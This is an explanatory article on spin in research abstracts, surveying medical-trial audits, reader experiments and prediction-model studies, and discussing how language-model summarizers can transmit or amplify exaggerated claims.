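# Spin in machine-learning abstracts and how automated summarizers pass it on

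## What spin is and how it reaches a reader

Spin is reporting that makes a study's results look stronger, broader or more favourable than the evidence supports, whether or not the authors intended it. Medical researchers have done most of the work measuring it. They have found it in every part of a paper, but have studied abstracts most closely. People now also feed abstracts to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Many readers learn about a study only from the summary such a program produces, so an exaggeration can be repeated several times before anyone acts on it.

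An invented example shows how spin reaches a reader. A research group develops a new way of training language models to reason. They test it on one small model against a baseline, the existing method it has to beat, using five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with known answers. They decide beforehand to judge the method by its average score across all five.

| Benchmark (% correct) | New method | Baseline |
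|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 62 | 56 |
| Logic puzzles | 48 | 47 |
| Science questions | 55 | 55 |
| Writing code | 40 | 41 |
| Reading comprehension | 70 | 71 |
| Average | 55 | 54 |

Retraining from a different random starting point moves the average by about a point and a half either way, so a lead of one point could be luck. The table already leaves out that the group tried forty settings for the new method and ran the baseline on its default settings, which they mention only in an appendix.

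A research group writes in an abstract that its method "improves reasoning in language models, with gains of up to 6 points on standard benchmarks". The number is correct, but the abstract omits the average gain, the four benchmarks where scores changed little or not at all, and the fact that the group tested only one small model. A chatbot then shortens the abstract to one line, which drops "up to" and states that the method improves language models' reasoning by 6 points. An engineer choosing a training method for a much larger model that will write code reads that line, adopts the method and cancels the comparison she had planned. She assumes the result applies to her model, although nobody has tried the method on one like it and the original table showed it a point behind on code.

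### The term and the forms it covers

The word "spin" came to science from politics and public relations. In *The rhetoric of research*, Horton (1995) applied it to the way authors present their own work, and wanted peer reviewers to examine a paper's language as well as its statistics. His example was a *Lancet* paper on a stomach bacterium and gastric cancer in 13 countries. The data showed that the cancer was more common where the infection was more common. In the discussion, the authors suggested that the infection causes the cancer, and Horton was surprised to find this speculation in the summary too.

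Horton was mostly concerned with wording. Van Hoesel points out in *A Brief Overview of Spin* that the concept widened fifteen years later to include choices about what to report. That step came from Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010), who found spin in the conclusions of 42 of the 72 trial abstracts they examined for *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*. By their definition, spin occurs when researchers, "whatever their motive", report a trial with a statistically nonsignificant primary outcome in a way that presents the treatment as beneficial or draws attention away from the nonsignificant result. The primary outcome is the measurement that the researchers name in advance as the main test of the treatment. A difference is statistically significant if a treatment with no effect would rarely (by convention, less than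 5% of the time) produce one at least as large. A nonsignificant result leaves open whether the treatment works.

Later researchers extended the definition to other kinds of study. In *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (2015), Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues read 128 abstracts of studies that tested a treatment without randomly assigning patients to it, and found at least one form of spin in 107. Their examples come from real abstracts and cover the main forms.

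Selective reporting means reporting the outcomes that came out well and leaving out others. The abstract of a study of internet-based therapy for 23 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder reports that the therapy reduced symptoms and improved general functioning. It omits quality of life, which the researchers also measured and which did not improve. In outcome switching, a closely related practice, researchers change the primary outcome between plan and report. The change can be small. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) gives an example in which the planned outcome was "pain severity and knee range of motion" and the reported one was "pain".

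Authors can also report everything and then draw a conclusion that the results don't support. In a study of 66 patients, the authors wrote that a machine for chest compressions "resulted in a higher rate of survival to hospital" than compressions by hand. Their evidence was an odds ratio of 1.69. The odds of survival are the number of patients who survive divided by the number who die. The odds ratio is the odds in the machine group divided by the odds in the manual group, so 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 0.79 to 3.63. This means the data were about as compatible with the machine cutting the odds of survival by a fifth as with it more than tripling them.

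Boutron and Ravaud (2018) warn in *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature* that odds ratios also mislead when the event is common. If 80 of 100 patients survive in one group and 60 of 100 in the other, the odds of survival are 4 and 1.5, so the odds ratio is 2.67, but survival is only 1.33 times as common in the first group.

Unjustified causal language was the most common form of spin in Lazarus and colleagues' sample, appearing in 68 of the 128 abstracts. One team gave an antiviral drug to ten patients with an inflamed retina and wrote that treatment "resulted in complete resolution". They had no untreated patients for comparison, so they could not know how many would have recovered anyway. Causal wording is fine when the study design supports it, and Lazarus and colleagues did not count it as spin in studies that used certain statistical methods meant to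 compensate for the lack of randomization.

The remaining form of spin is extrapolation to untested cases. A study of colorectal cancer stated that its programme could affect "other cancers or chronic diseases".

One sentence of the invented abstract contains all of these. "Up to 6 points" gives only the best of five results. "Improves reasoning" is a conclusion that the average doesn't support. Crediting the method is a causal claim, but forty rounds of tuning might explain the lead just as well. "Language models" generalizes from a test of one model to all of them.

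Deciding what counts as spin takes judgement. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, reviewed 35 reports and sorted their definitions of spin into four groups, from misleading reporting practices in general to causal claims in particular. Most of the research teams had two or more people assess each article independently because they accepted that the assessment was subjective. Estimates of how common spin is therefore depend a good deal on who assessed the articles and what criteria they used.

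### Fraud, publication bias and promotional language

Spin distorts the reporting of research "without actually lying", in Boutron and Ravaud's phrase, whereas fraud puts false data into the record. *Language Bias in Health Research* similarly distinguishes fabricating data, a numeric offence, from sensationalizing findings, a linguistic one. The distinction is less clear in practice, since Boutron and Ravaud's own list of spin practices includes falsely describing a trial as randomized. It is also hard to draw the distinction by intent, because they think it almost impossible to tell whether spin comes from ignorance, habit, unconscious bias or a wish to mislead. Funding source has not helped identify spin so far, since industry-funded studies were about as likely to contain it as others when Chiu and colleagues pooled seven reports covering 1,110 studies.

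Publication bias keeps whole studies with disappointing results out of print. de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, could study both publication bias and spin in the same 105 antidepressant trials because the US drug regulator holds results that companies never published. The regulator judged 53 trials positive and 52 negative or questionable. All but one of the positive trials were published, compared with 25 of the others. Ten of those 25 were reported as positive because the authors left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the primary outcome for a secondary one. In five of the remaining 15, the authors concluded in the abstract that the drug worked. In five more they hinted at a benefit, and in one, which had no abstract, they wrote of a "trend for efficacy" in the discussion. In four of the 77 published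 trials, the authors reported unambiguously that the drug had done no better than placebo.

De Vries and colleagues count the swapped outcomes as a separate bias, while Ajdovec and colleagues call them spin, so totals from different studies aren't always comparable. The difference between spin and unpublished trials matters to anyone summarizing research, because a careful reader can often find spin by comparing the full paper's conclusions with its results, but can't discover the 28 unpublished trials from a single paper.

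Promotional language is easier to count than either. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, searched more than 130,000 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* for 139 words such as "unprecedented" and "alarming". The average abstract had one or two. Each extra percentage point of such words was associated with 9 to 14% more citations a year. This gives authors a motive to use them, though the correlation doesn't establish that the words caused the citations. A word count is a poor test for spin, because some findings are unprecedented and "stellar" in an astronomy abstract usually refers to stars. Lazarus and colleagues do count words like "excellent" as one type of spin, which they found in 33 abstracts. But the invented abstract above contains no such words, so a filter for promotional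 language would not catch it.

### Faithful to the text, or to the evidence

Abstracts matter because many readers go no further. Journals and conferences usually limit their length, so abstracts must leave things out, and the full article may be behind a paywall. In a 2024 survey by Shiely and colleagues, cited by van Hoesel, 98.6% of health researchers read the abstract first. Clinicians read abstracts about 2.4 times as often as whole papers, according to research cited in *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) found that, outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tend to make stronger claims than the discussion sections of the same papers. *Less is More* (2026) notes that builders of scientific summarization datasets commonly treat a paper's own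 abstract as the ideal, or "gold", summary, despite evidence that abstracts can contain spin.

Researchers who build summarizers usually say that a good summary should agree with its source text. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (2021) defines a faithful summary as one with no information from outside its source, and a factual summary as one that may add outside information if it is correct. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) uses the same pair of terms in its title. A true statement can still be unfaithful. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), "water is odorless" is unfaithful to a passage stating that water has a smell.

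For research papers, faithfulness to the evidence is a more useful standard than general truth. A claim is faithful if it goes no further than the study's own methods and results allow. Nobody can look up whether a new drug or training method works, so readers can only check the claim against the study, and an abstract is only its authors' account of that study.

Yun and colleagues reproduce a real abstract whose conclusion is more favorable than its results. In a trial with 400 breast cancer patients, the disease progressed on treatment A at 0.92 times the rate on comparator B, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The difference was not statistically significant, and the interval is consistent with A being somewhat better or somewhat worse than B. The trial's authors concluded that A was "at least as effective". A version rewritten without spin concludes that A was not more effective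 and adds the death rates, 35.4% on A and 33.5% on B. A sharp reader of the original could catch the problem from the confidence interval but could not learn the death rates, which the abstract omits. If a language model condensed the original to "treatment A works at least as well as comparator B", the summary would be faithful to the text but still misleading.

The usual checks would let that summary through. In a prompt from *Averaging Bias* (2026), the checker sees one source document and one summary sentence, and must decide whether the document directly supports the sentence. If the document is the spun abstract, the answer is yes. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) finds the same weakness in summaries that copy whole sentences, since a biased selection of accurate sentences can give a wrong impression. Qualifiers are at particular risk of being dropped. Under the guidelines in *Towards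 Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence may omit details or use broader terms if it keeps the original meaning. An annotator might well decide that "language models" preserves the meaning of "one small language model". This leniency is probably harmless for news, but a research claim may depend entirely on the omitted detail.

### Susceptibility, transmission and amplification

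Three things can go wrong when a language model handles a spun abstract. Susceptibility is how far the spin changes the model's judgement of the study. Transmission is spin from the abstract that is repeated in the summary. Amplification is exaggeration in the summary that was not in the abstract.

Suppose claims could be scored for strength from 0 to 10, and the evidence supports a 3, the abstract reads as a 6 and the summary as an 8. The abstract then contains 3 points of spin, and the summary transmits all 3 and amplifies the claim by another 2. If the summary had scored 5, it would have transmitted 2 points and added none. To measure susceptibility, a researcher would instead ask a reader to rate the study with spin and without it, then take the difference between the ratings. In the invented case, "language models" was transmitted spin, while the change from "up to 6 points" to "6 points"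 was amplification.

Each of the three can occur without the others. A program that copies out an abstract's last sentence transmits any spin in it without forming a judgement of the study. A model could also rate a treatment too highly and still summarize it without exaggeration, and a model can amplify an abstract that had no spin. Amplification makes a summary unfaithful to the abstract, so comparing the two can reveal it, but transmission can be detected only by checking the summary against the evidence.

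Yun and colleagues tested whether models are susceptible to spin and whether they pass it on, and wrote that whether models amplify it "remains unclear". Chance affects how much any such test can establish. A language model assigns a score to each possible next word and draws from the resulting probabilities, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how often it draws lower-scoring words. With score s and temperature T, a word's probability is proportional to e^(s/T). If the only candidates are "improves", with a score of 2, and "may", with a score of 1, the model picks "improves" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 it always picks the highest-scoring word. So at temperatures above 0, the same model can keep a hedge in one run and drop it in the next. Researchers who want repeatable output often set the temperature to 0, as Ajdovec and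 colleagues did.

Reading thousands of summaries by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model as a judge, giving it a text and a question and recording its rating. To measure how much spin carried over into plain-language summaries, Yun and colleagues had three models rate summaries written by 22 models. The ratings depended more on which model was judging than on which had written the summary. A judge may also be susceptible to spin, and Yun and colleagues did not compare the judges' ratings with those of lay readers. Their test is therefore good evidence that spin in the summaries sways other models, but weaker evidence that it sways patients.

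## Cancer trial abstracts with and without spin

Most measurements of spin come from randomized trials whose primary outcome was not statistically significant. These trials are convenient because the researchers named the main test in advance and the treatment failed it, so an auditor can check whether they admit this in the abstract.

### How often authors spin a disappointing trial

*Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* is a 2010 audit whose method many later auditors borrowed. Boutron's team searched a medical database for trials published in December 2006. They examined 616 reports and kept the 72 that compared separate groups of patients, clearly identified a primary outcome and had a nonsignificant result for it. Two readers used a standard form, which the team had pilot-tested, to record where they found spin in each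 article.

| Part of the article | Articles with spin (of 72) |
|---|---|
| Title | 13 (18%) |
| Abstract: results | 27 (38%) |
| Abstract: conclusions | 42 (58%) |
| Main text: results | 21 (29%) |
| Main text: discussion | 31 (43%) |
| Main text: conclusions | 36 (50%) |

Spin was more common in the abstracts than in the articles they summarized, in both results and conclusions. In 17 of the 72 abstracts, the conclusion dealt only with how well the treatment worked. The sample covers a single month of publishing, and the confidence interval for the 58% figure is 46% to 70%.

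Later audits mostly found similar rates. In 2017, Chiu and colleagues compiled five measurements of how often spin appeared in the abstracts of such trials, with a median of 60.5% and a range of 40% to 68%. They also pooled severity ratings, and 141 of 474 abstracts had a "high" level of spin in their conclusions. Signs of a high level included expressing no uncertainty, not mentioning the nonsignificant primary outcome, and recommending the treatment for clinical use.

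Ajdovec and colleagues cite four audits for their statement that 47 to 71% of abstracts contain spin. The 71% may be a slip, because Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues, in one of those audits, *“Spin” in wound care research* (2013), found spin in 71% of main texts but in only 17 of 27 abstracts (63%). In another, *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (2019), Khan and colleagues found it in 53 of 93 abstracts (57%).

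Some specialties fall outside the range. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* (2023) found spin in 40 of 51 abstracts, while *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* (2022), which covers five leading journals, found it in about a third. For cancer, *Evaluation of spin in oncology clinical trials* (2019) found it in 46 of 124. The spin in those cancer abstracts most often relied on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for survival.

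This spread probably reflects both real differences between fields and journals and differences in what the auditors counted as spin. The dentistry auditors counted emphasizing that patients on the new treatment had improved since the start of the trial, which means little if the comparison group improved too. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) also counts blaming a null result on the trial's design.

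None of these rates applies to medical research as a whole. Chiu and colleagues had only two measurements of spin in the abstracts of trials that test whether one treatment beats another, regardless of their results: 10% and 23%. Audits of nonsignificant results would also miss biased reporting in successful trials. The Scientist's *Spinning Clinical Trials* describes a University of Toronto analysis of 164 phase III trials, the large late-stage tests of a treatment. The analysts found biased reporting of toxic side effects in two-thirds of them, particularly where the treatment had met its main goal.

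### One breast cancer trial, written up twice

In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) tested whether spin changes readers' minds, which an audit of how common it is cannot establish. It was the earliest randomized experiment on the question that Chiu and colleagues found. The experiment used 30 published abstracts of cancer trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, all with spin in the conclusion. According to *Impact of "Spin" on the Interpretation of Results of Randomized Trials*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the experiment's registration, each trial had two groups and at least 100 patients, and ten of the 30 conclusions contained no acknowledgment of the nonsignificant result.

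One researcher rewrote each abstract without spin, staying within 25 words of the original length, and another checked the result. The team also removed the names of authors, journals and trials. They called the drugs "treatment A" and "comparator B" so that readers could not rely on what they already knew.

Yun and colleagues reproduce one of these pairs, from a breast cancer trial. The primary outcome was time to progression, or how long patients went before their disease got worse. Both versions give a hazard ratio (the relative rate of progression) of 0.92, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.14, so the data were compatible with progression anywhere from 26% slower to 14% faster on A. The versions differ in the wording around these numbers and in which other results they include.

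| | Original, with spin | Rewritten, without spin |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the main result | A "was as effective as" B | A "was not more effective than" B |
| Time to treatment failure | Left out | 4.6 months on A, 3.3 on B; hazard ratio 0.96 (0.77 to 1.19) |
| Deaths | Left out | 73 on A (35.4%), 65 on B (33.5%) |
| Patients with any clinical benefit | 42.2% on A, 36.1% on B (P = .26) | Left out |
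| Median length of response, among patients who responded | 19.0 months on A, 10.8 on B | Left out |
| Conclusion | "at least as effective", "an additional treatment option" | "not more effective" |

The most striking numbers in the original abstract are the median response lengths of 19.0 and 10.8 months. Only 17.5% of each group responded to treatment, so these medians come from about 36 patients on A and 34 on B. Patients were randomly assigned to a drug, but comparing only the responders is not a randomized comparison, because the two sets of responders may differ in other ways. The rewritten version keeps a comparison of response length that uses all the patients, which did favour A.

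A difference in death rates of two percentage points among 400 patients is well within chance, so it is not evidence that A was worse. Leaving out the death rates still mattered, because most of the remaining secondary results leaned towards A.

In several of the audits that Chiu and colleagues reviewed, the most common form of spin was to treat a nonsignificant difference as proof that two treatments were equally good. To support that claim, researchers need to decide in advance how much worse the new treatment could be and still count as equivalent. If the breast cancer team had set the limit at 25% faster progression, their upper bound of 14% would have been within it. Neither version of the abstract gives a limit, so readers could not check the claim "as effective as", though it was plausible.

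The rewritten wording can also mislead, because readers can easily take "not more effective" to mean that A has no advantage, when the data leave room for a sizeable one. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) checked the conclusions of trial abstracts for this mistake of treating a lack of evidence for an effect as evidence that there is none, and reported that misinterpretation of nonsignificant results was common. Readers in the 2014 experiment may therefore have been comparing an abstract that leaned towards the treatment with one that leaned slightly against it, so some of the gap between their ratings could come from the rewriting.

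### What 300 cancer researchers made of the abstracts

The readers were 300 clinicians who had published cancer trials, were running them, or reviewed applications for French national grants. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, 169 were from Europe, 77 from the United States and 20 from Canada. Each read one randomly assigned abstract, with 150 reading a version with spin and 150 reading one rewritten without it. The researchers told them only that the survey was about interpreting abstracts. The clinicians answered five questions on scales from 0 to 10.

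| Question | Mean with spin | Mean without spin | Difference | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would treatment A benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | +0.71 | .030 |
| How rigorous was the study? | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 | .034 |
| How important was it? | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 | .18 |
| Do you want to read the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | +0.77 | .029 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | +0.64 | .061 |

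The question about benefit was the primary outcome. Spin raised the rating, but both averages are well below the middle of the scale, so most of these readers were doubtful about the treatment whichever version they saw. The team had planned for a difference of one point, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.07 to 1.35. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that spin has some effect on experts, but poor evidence of the effect's size.

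*Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians* (Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar experiment and puts the 2014 effect at about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a measure of how much ratings vary from reader to reader. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of a spun abstract would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of a rewritten one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

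The lower score for rigour is harder to explain. Readers may have noticed problems in the spun abstracts and still let the conclusion sway them. Or the rewritten versions may have looked like the work of more careful researchers because they reported fuller results. The published interval for that difference, −1.13 to 0.05, is apparently missing a minus sign before 0.05, because an interval that includes zero does not fit a P value of .034. Asking five questions also made it more likely that one of the secondary results would reach significance by chance.

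Yun and colleagues later gave the same pairs to language models.

### Repeating the experiment

In his overview of spin research, van Hoesel describes the evidence about spin's effect on readers as mixed, since two experiments found an effect and two did not. The four experiments differ so much in design that simply counting the results on each side is misleading.

Shinohara and colleagues objected that the 2014 team had changed every section of the abstracts, so nobody could tell which changes had affected the ratings. They took five abstracts of psychiatric trials, made sure each stated the primary outcome and its result, and varied only the conclusion. They randomly assigned 622 Japanese primary care physicians to read one version of one abstract. The overstated conclusions raised the rating of benefit by 0.07 points, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.42. Readers also noticed the overstatement,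 rating the accurate conclusions almost a point more valid.

This is good evidence that an overstated conclusion has little effect when the abstract clearly states the disappointing result just before it. It is weaker evidence about abstracts that omit the result. Some of the overstatements were also mild. One team wrote that their findings were "strong evidence" that exercise does not relieve hot flushes, and added that it might slightly improve sleep and mood. A physician who read that would be unlikely to think the main result was positive. Fewer than one in ten of the 7,040 invited physicians took part, and they may have been the ones most interested in reading research.

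The effect was far larger in an experiment by Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*. They wrote four versions of an abstract about two imaginary drugs for back pain, Naranex and Bulofil. In every version, Naranex was 1.31 points better on a 24-point disability scale. The difference was just significant in two versions (P = 0.04) and just short of significance in the other two (P = 0.06), and one version in each pair contained spin. The 297 people who completed the questionnaire, most of them students, rated how much they agreed that Naranex was better, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

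When the result was nonsignificant, spin raised the median answer from 1 to 6. When it was significant, the median was 7 with or without spin, so spin had no room to raise it. The spin was heavy. The title said that Naranex had improved patients' condition, and the abstract played up results for women and for patients who took their pills reliably. The test also used a single invented abstract and mostly inexperienced readers, so the size of the increase may not carry over to real abstracts.

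Removing the spin did not make readers read the evidence well. Those given the plain version flatly disagreed that Naranex was better, although the estimate favoured it and almost all of the interval, −0.08 to 2.70, did too. Changing P from 0.06 to 0.04 moved the median answer from 1 to 7, slightly more than spin did. These readers seem to have looked for a verdict and accepted whichever one they found in the abstract.

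The newest experiment is closest to the original. In *The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts*, van Hoesel and Bakker (2026) rewrote ten abstracts on behavioural treatments for depression and recruited 190 clinicians and clinical researchers. The perceived effectiveness of the treatment was 0.53 higher with spin (interval −0.01 to 1.07). The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect of spin and no effect, was 1.8, too close to 1 to favour either.

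Their result is better described as inconclusive, although they concluded that spin had no convincing impact and van Hoesel's overview lists the preprint among the experiments that found no effect. Judging by the uncertainty they report, an effect of 0.53 is roughly 0.3 standard deviations, which is about what the 2014 team found, but it was estimated from 110 fewer readers. Together, the experiments suggest that spin throughout an abstract probably has a small effect on expert readers, and that a large effect is unlikely if the abstract states the primary result clearly.

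### Press releases, news and patients

Patients seldom read abstracts, but they do read news stories, many of which start from a press release. To trace spin along this route, researchers collected press releases posted between December 2009 and March 2010 on EurekAlert!, a service that distributes science news to journalists. Of the 498 releases, 70 described randomized trials with two groups. The researchers found spin in the conclusions of 28 of the 70 abstracts (40%) and in 33 of the press releases (47%). News stories covered 41 of the trials, and 21 of those stories (51%) contained spin.

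The percentages rise only slightly from one step to the next, which suggests that press officers and journalists mostly passed on spin that was already there. Press releases were 5.6 times as likely to contain spin if the abstract's conclusion did. Sample size, funding source and the type of journal made no clear difference after adjustment for spin in the abstract. This was an observational study of 70 trials, so it can't rule out that some research teams oversell their work in both abstracts and press releases.

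Journalists can also add errors that have nothing to do with spin. The ASCO Post's story on the 2014 experiment described the rewritten abstracts as the ones with spin, when the spin was in the originals.

In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news stories*, Boutron and colleagues (2019) had patients and their caregivers rate the benefit of a treatment after reading a news story with or without spin. Each trial used stories about a different stage of drug research.

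| Research behind the story | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical, before any tests in people | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trials without randomization | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Late-stage randomized trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

For the late-stage trials, the gap between ratings with and without spin is about one standard deviation, four times the effect on cancer researchers in 2014. Patients and caregivers may be easier to sway than people who run trials, but they were also reading news stories, which may contain fewer numbers to set against an enthusiastic sentence. No experiment here gave both groups the same text, so the two explanations can't be separated. Even without spin, readers rated preclinical treatments above those from late-stage trials, although a drug that has not yet reached patients is much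 further from proven use.

### What journals have tried

The main remedy has been a checklist for abstracts, added in 2008 to CONSORT, a set of reporting standards for randomized trials that many medical journals endorse. Abstracts that follow the checklist identify the primary outcome, give its result for each group with an estimate of the effect and its precision, and mention harms.

There is little sign that the guideline has reduced spin. Shinohara and colleagues judged in 2017 that abstract conclusions were still poor despite it. The 2010 audit, which covered articles from before the guideline, found spin in 58% of abstract conclusions. The later cardiovascular audit found it in 45%, and the later dentistry audit in 76%. The audits covered different fields, so they are weak evidence of a trend in either direction.

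*Analysis of 567,758 randomized controlled trials published over 30 years reveals trends* (2022) tracked one narrow kind of spin, wording that makes a nonsignificant result sound like a near success. It used a computer search for more than 500 such phrases. The use of individual phrases rose and fell, but their overall frequency stayed roughly stable over the three decades. Most of the phrases that the researchers checked by hand described P values between 0.05 and 0.15. The search found only exact matches to the listed phrases, so the true frequency is probably higher.

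Adding warnings has not obviously helped either. An experiment with 300 trial-report authors tested a standard limitations section in the abstracts of systematic reviews, which pool the results of many studies. The section made no clear difference to readers' confidence in the results. Chiu and colleagues instead want reviewers and editors to check each conclusion against the results, and universities to stop rewarding positive findings so heavily.

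Shinohara and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the checklist's main requirement, since physicians who could see the primary result were hard to mislead about the treatment's benefit. But a journal can require the numbers and still publish a spun conclusion. The breast cancer abstract included the hazard ratio and its interval, followed by the claim that treatment A was "at least as effective".

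## Spin in studies of medical prediction models

The trial audits relied on a primary outcome named in advance, which studies of clinical prediction models rarely have. These models are formulas or programs that estimate the chance that a patient has a disease or will have a later event, such as death within a year of a cancer diagnosis. Researchers often build several models, measure each in several ways and choose one afterwards, so an auditor has no failed primary outcome to look for in the abstract.

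### How researchers test a prediction model

In a development study, researchers fit a model to the records of past patients and report how well it predicts, mainly in terms of discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. Researchers usually measure it with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is how well the predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome.

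A prediction model can have good discrimination but poor calibration. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, point out that adding 0.1 to every predicted probability would leave discrimination unchanged. A doctor who used that model to treat everyone with a predicted risk above 15% would treat patients whose real risk was 6%, and the abstract could still report an excellent AUC.

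Models also tend to perform best on the patients whose data was used to develop them. External validation tests a model on new patients, who may come from a later period, another hospital or country, or another kind of care. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that under 4% of machine-learning studies in leading medical informatics journals include it. A model that has not been externally validated may fail once doctors rely on it. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* lists the Epic Sepsis Model among the well-known failures. This hospital warning tool missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and raised alerts for nearly one in five admissions.

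### Spin without a primary outcome

Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2024), in *SPIN-PM*, drew up criteria for spin in these studies through meetings of eight specialists. They divide spin into misleading interpretation, which covers claims about performance that the study doesn't support, and misleading transportability, which covers untested claims that a model will work in routine care or for other patients. They also count distortion in the opposite direction, where a team dismisses an existing model after one poor result to justify building its own.

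The framework lists seven "spin practices" and 14 "facilitators". A spin practice is a verifiable mismatch between what researchers did and how they describe it. A facilitator is a gap or flaw in the reporting that forces the reader to guess. Selective reporting is only a facilitator because nobody can verify it without a protocol (a plan written before the study), and researchers seldom publish one for these studies.

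That rule is sensible for an auditor, but it sorts problems by how easily a reader can prove them, and the ones that are hard to prove may mislead more. Calling a mediocre model "excellent" counts as a spin practice, while building ten models and reporting only the best is at most a facilitator. Suppose all ten have a true AUC of 0.78, and their measured scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the ten will score about 0.81 on average. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because the errors are partly correlated when models are tested on the same patients. But a reader who saw only the best score would have no reason to discount it.

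### Sixty-two cancer studies

Dhiman and colleagues did their review before this framework was available, so they adapted criteria from trials and from studies of single risk factors. They collected 62 studies that used machine learning to predict cancer outcomes, all published between January and early September 2019. Two researchers extracted data from each paper, and a third settled disagreements. They checked seven areas: use of a reporting guideline, availability of a protocol, strong words, distorted graphs, comparisons between models, consistency within the main text, and consistency between the main text and the abstract. They described their findings as suggestive of spin and did not give an overall rate.

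None of the 62 teams had made a protocol available. The reviewers therefore compared each paper's methods section with its results, and found a mismatch in 15 studies (24%). The review's abstract gives this figure as 27%, which would be 17 studies. Thirteen of the 15 teams reported analyses they had not mentioned in the methods, such as a comparison between machine learning and an older statistical method. The other two teams left out planned work. One reported two of its five algorithms, and the other reported only the "most robust" of its four models.

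An extra analysis is not misleading in itself, and readers can allow for it if the authors say it was unplanned. The two omissions are more serious, and two is probably an undercount, since authors who write the methods section after seeing the results can leave a failed model out of both. Comparing published results with a public registration is a better check. *Discrepancies in reported results between trial registries and journal articles* (2025), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes such a comparison in clinical AI research. The researchers identified 1,863 publications with a trial registration number and observed selective reporting in 53.6% of cases. Registered trials differ from the cancer studies in many ways, but the gap between that rate and two in 62 suggests that comparing a paper's methods with its results misses a lot of selective reporting.

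Seven abstracts (11%) disagreed with their own main text, for instance about the study's setting, its sample size or which models the team had built. Dhiman and colleagues highlight the number of models, which ranged from 1 to 29 in the 46 abstracts that reported it, whereas no main text reported more than six. The maximum of 29 reflects only the most extreme abstract. The median was lower in the abstracts than in the main texts (one model versus two), and this smaller difference may matter more to readers, because someone who sees a single model in an abstract can't tell whether it was the only one built or the best of several.

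The reviewers also judged that ten abstracts (16%) had a conclusion inconsistent with the study's results. This finding is the closest match to what trial auditors measure. The rate is far below the 58% in the 2010 audit, but that audit covered only trials with a disappointing main result.

Comparisons between models look weaker than the consistency checks. Of 36 teams that built more than one model, 32 compared them in the discussion section, but none had listed the comparison as an aim or calculated how many patients it would need. Twelve concluded that machine learning had outperformed regression, the older method, often after comparing a flexible model with the simplest form of regression.

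### The audit of 423 studies

Yuan and Tan's audit, *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, was much broader. It used a modified version of the SPIN-PM criteria to assess 423 medical AI studies published in 2023, including both observational studies and tests of an intervention. They presented it at the Peer Review Congress, a conference for research on scientific publishing.

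| What the auditors recorded | Studies (of 423) |
|---|---|
| Strong statements in the main text, such as "clearly shows" | 300 (71%) |
| Abstract conclusion focused selectively on significant results | 236 (56%) |
| Qualifiers in the abstract suggesting stronger findings than warranted | 203 (48%) |
| AI described as superior to what it was compared with | 149 (35%) |
| Advice for clinical use with no external validation in the same study | 101 (24%) |
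| Leading words in the title | 38 (9%) |

The 24% figure is the most useful of these, although it is one of the smallest. It describes something a doctor might act on, and a second person could check it by looking for the recommendation and then for the validation. However, a team may have validated the model in an earlier paper, and passing one external test would not settle whether the model is valid. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) states, "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model."

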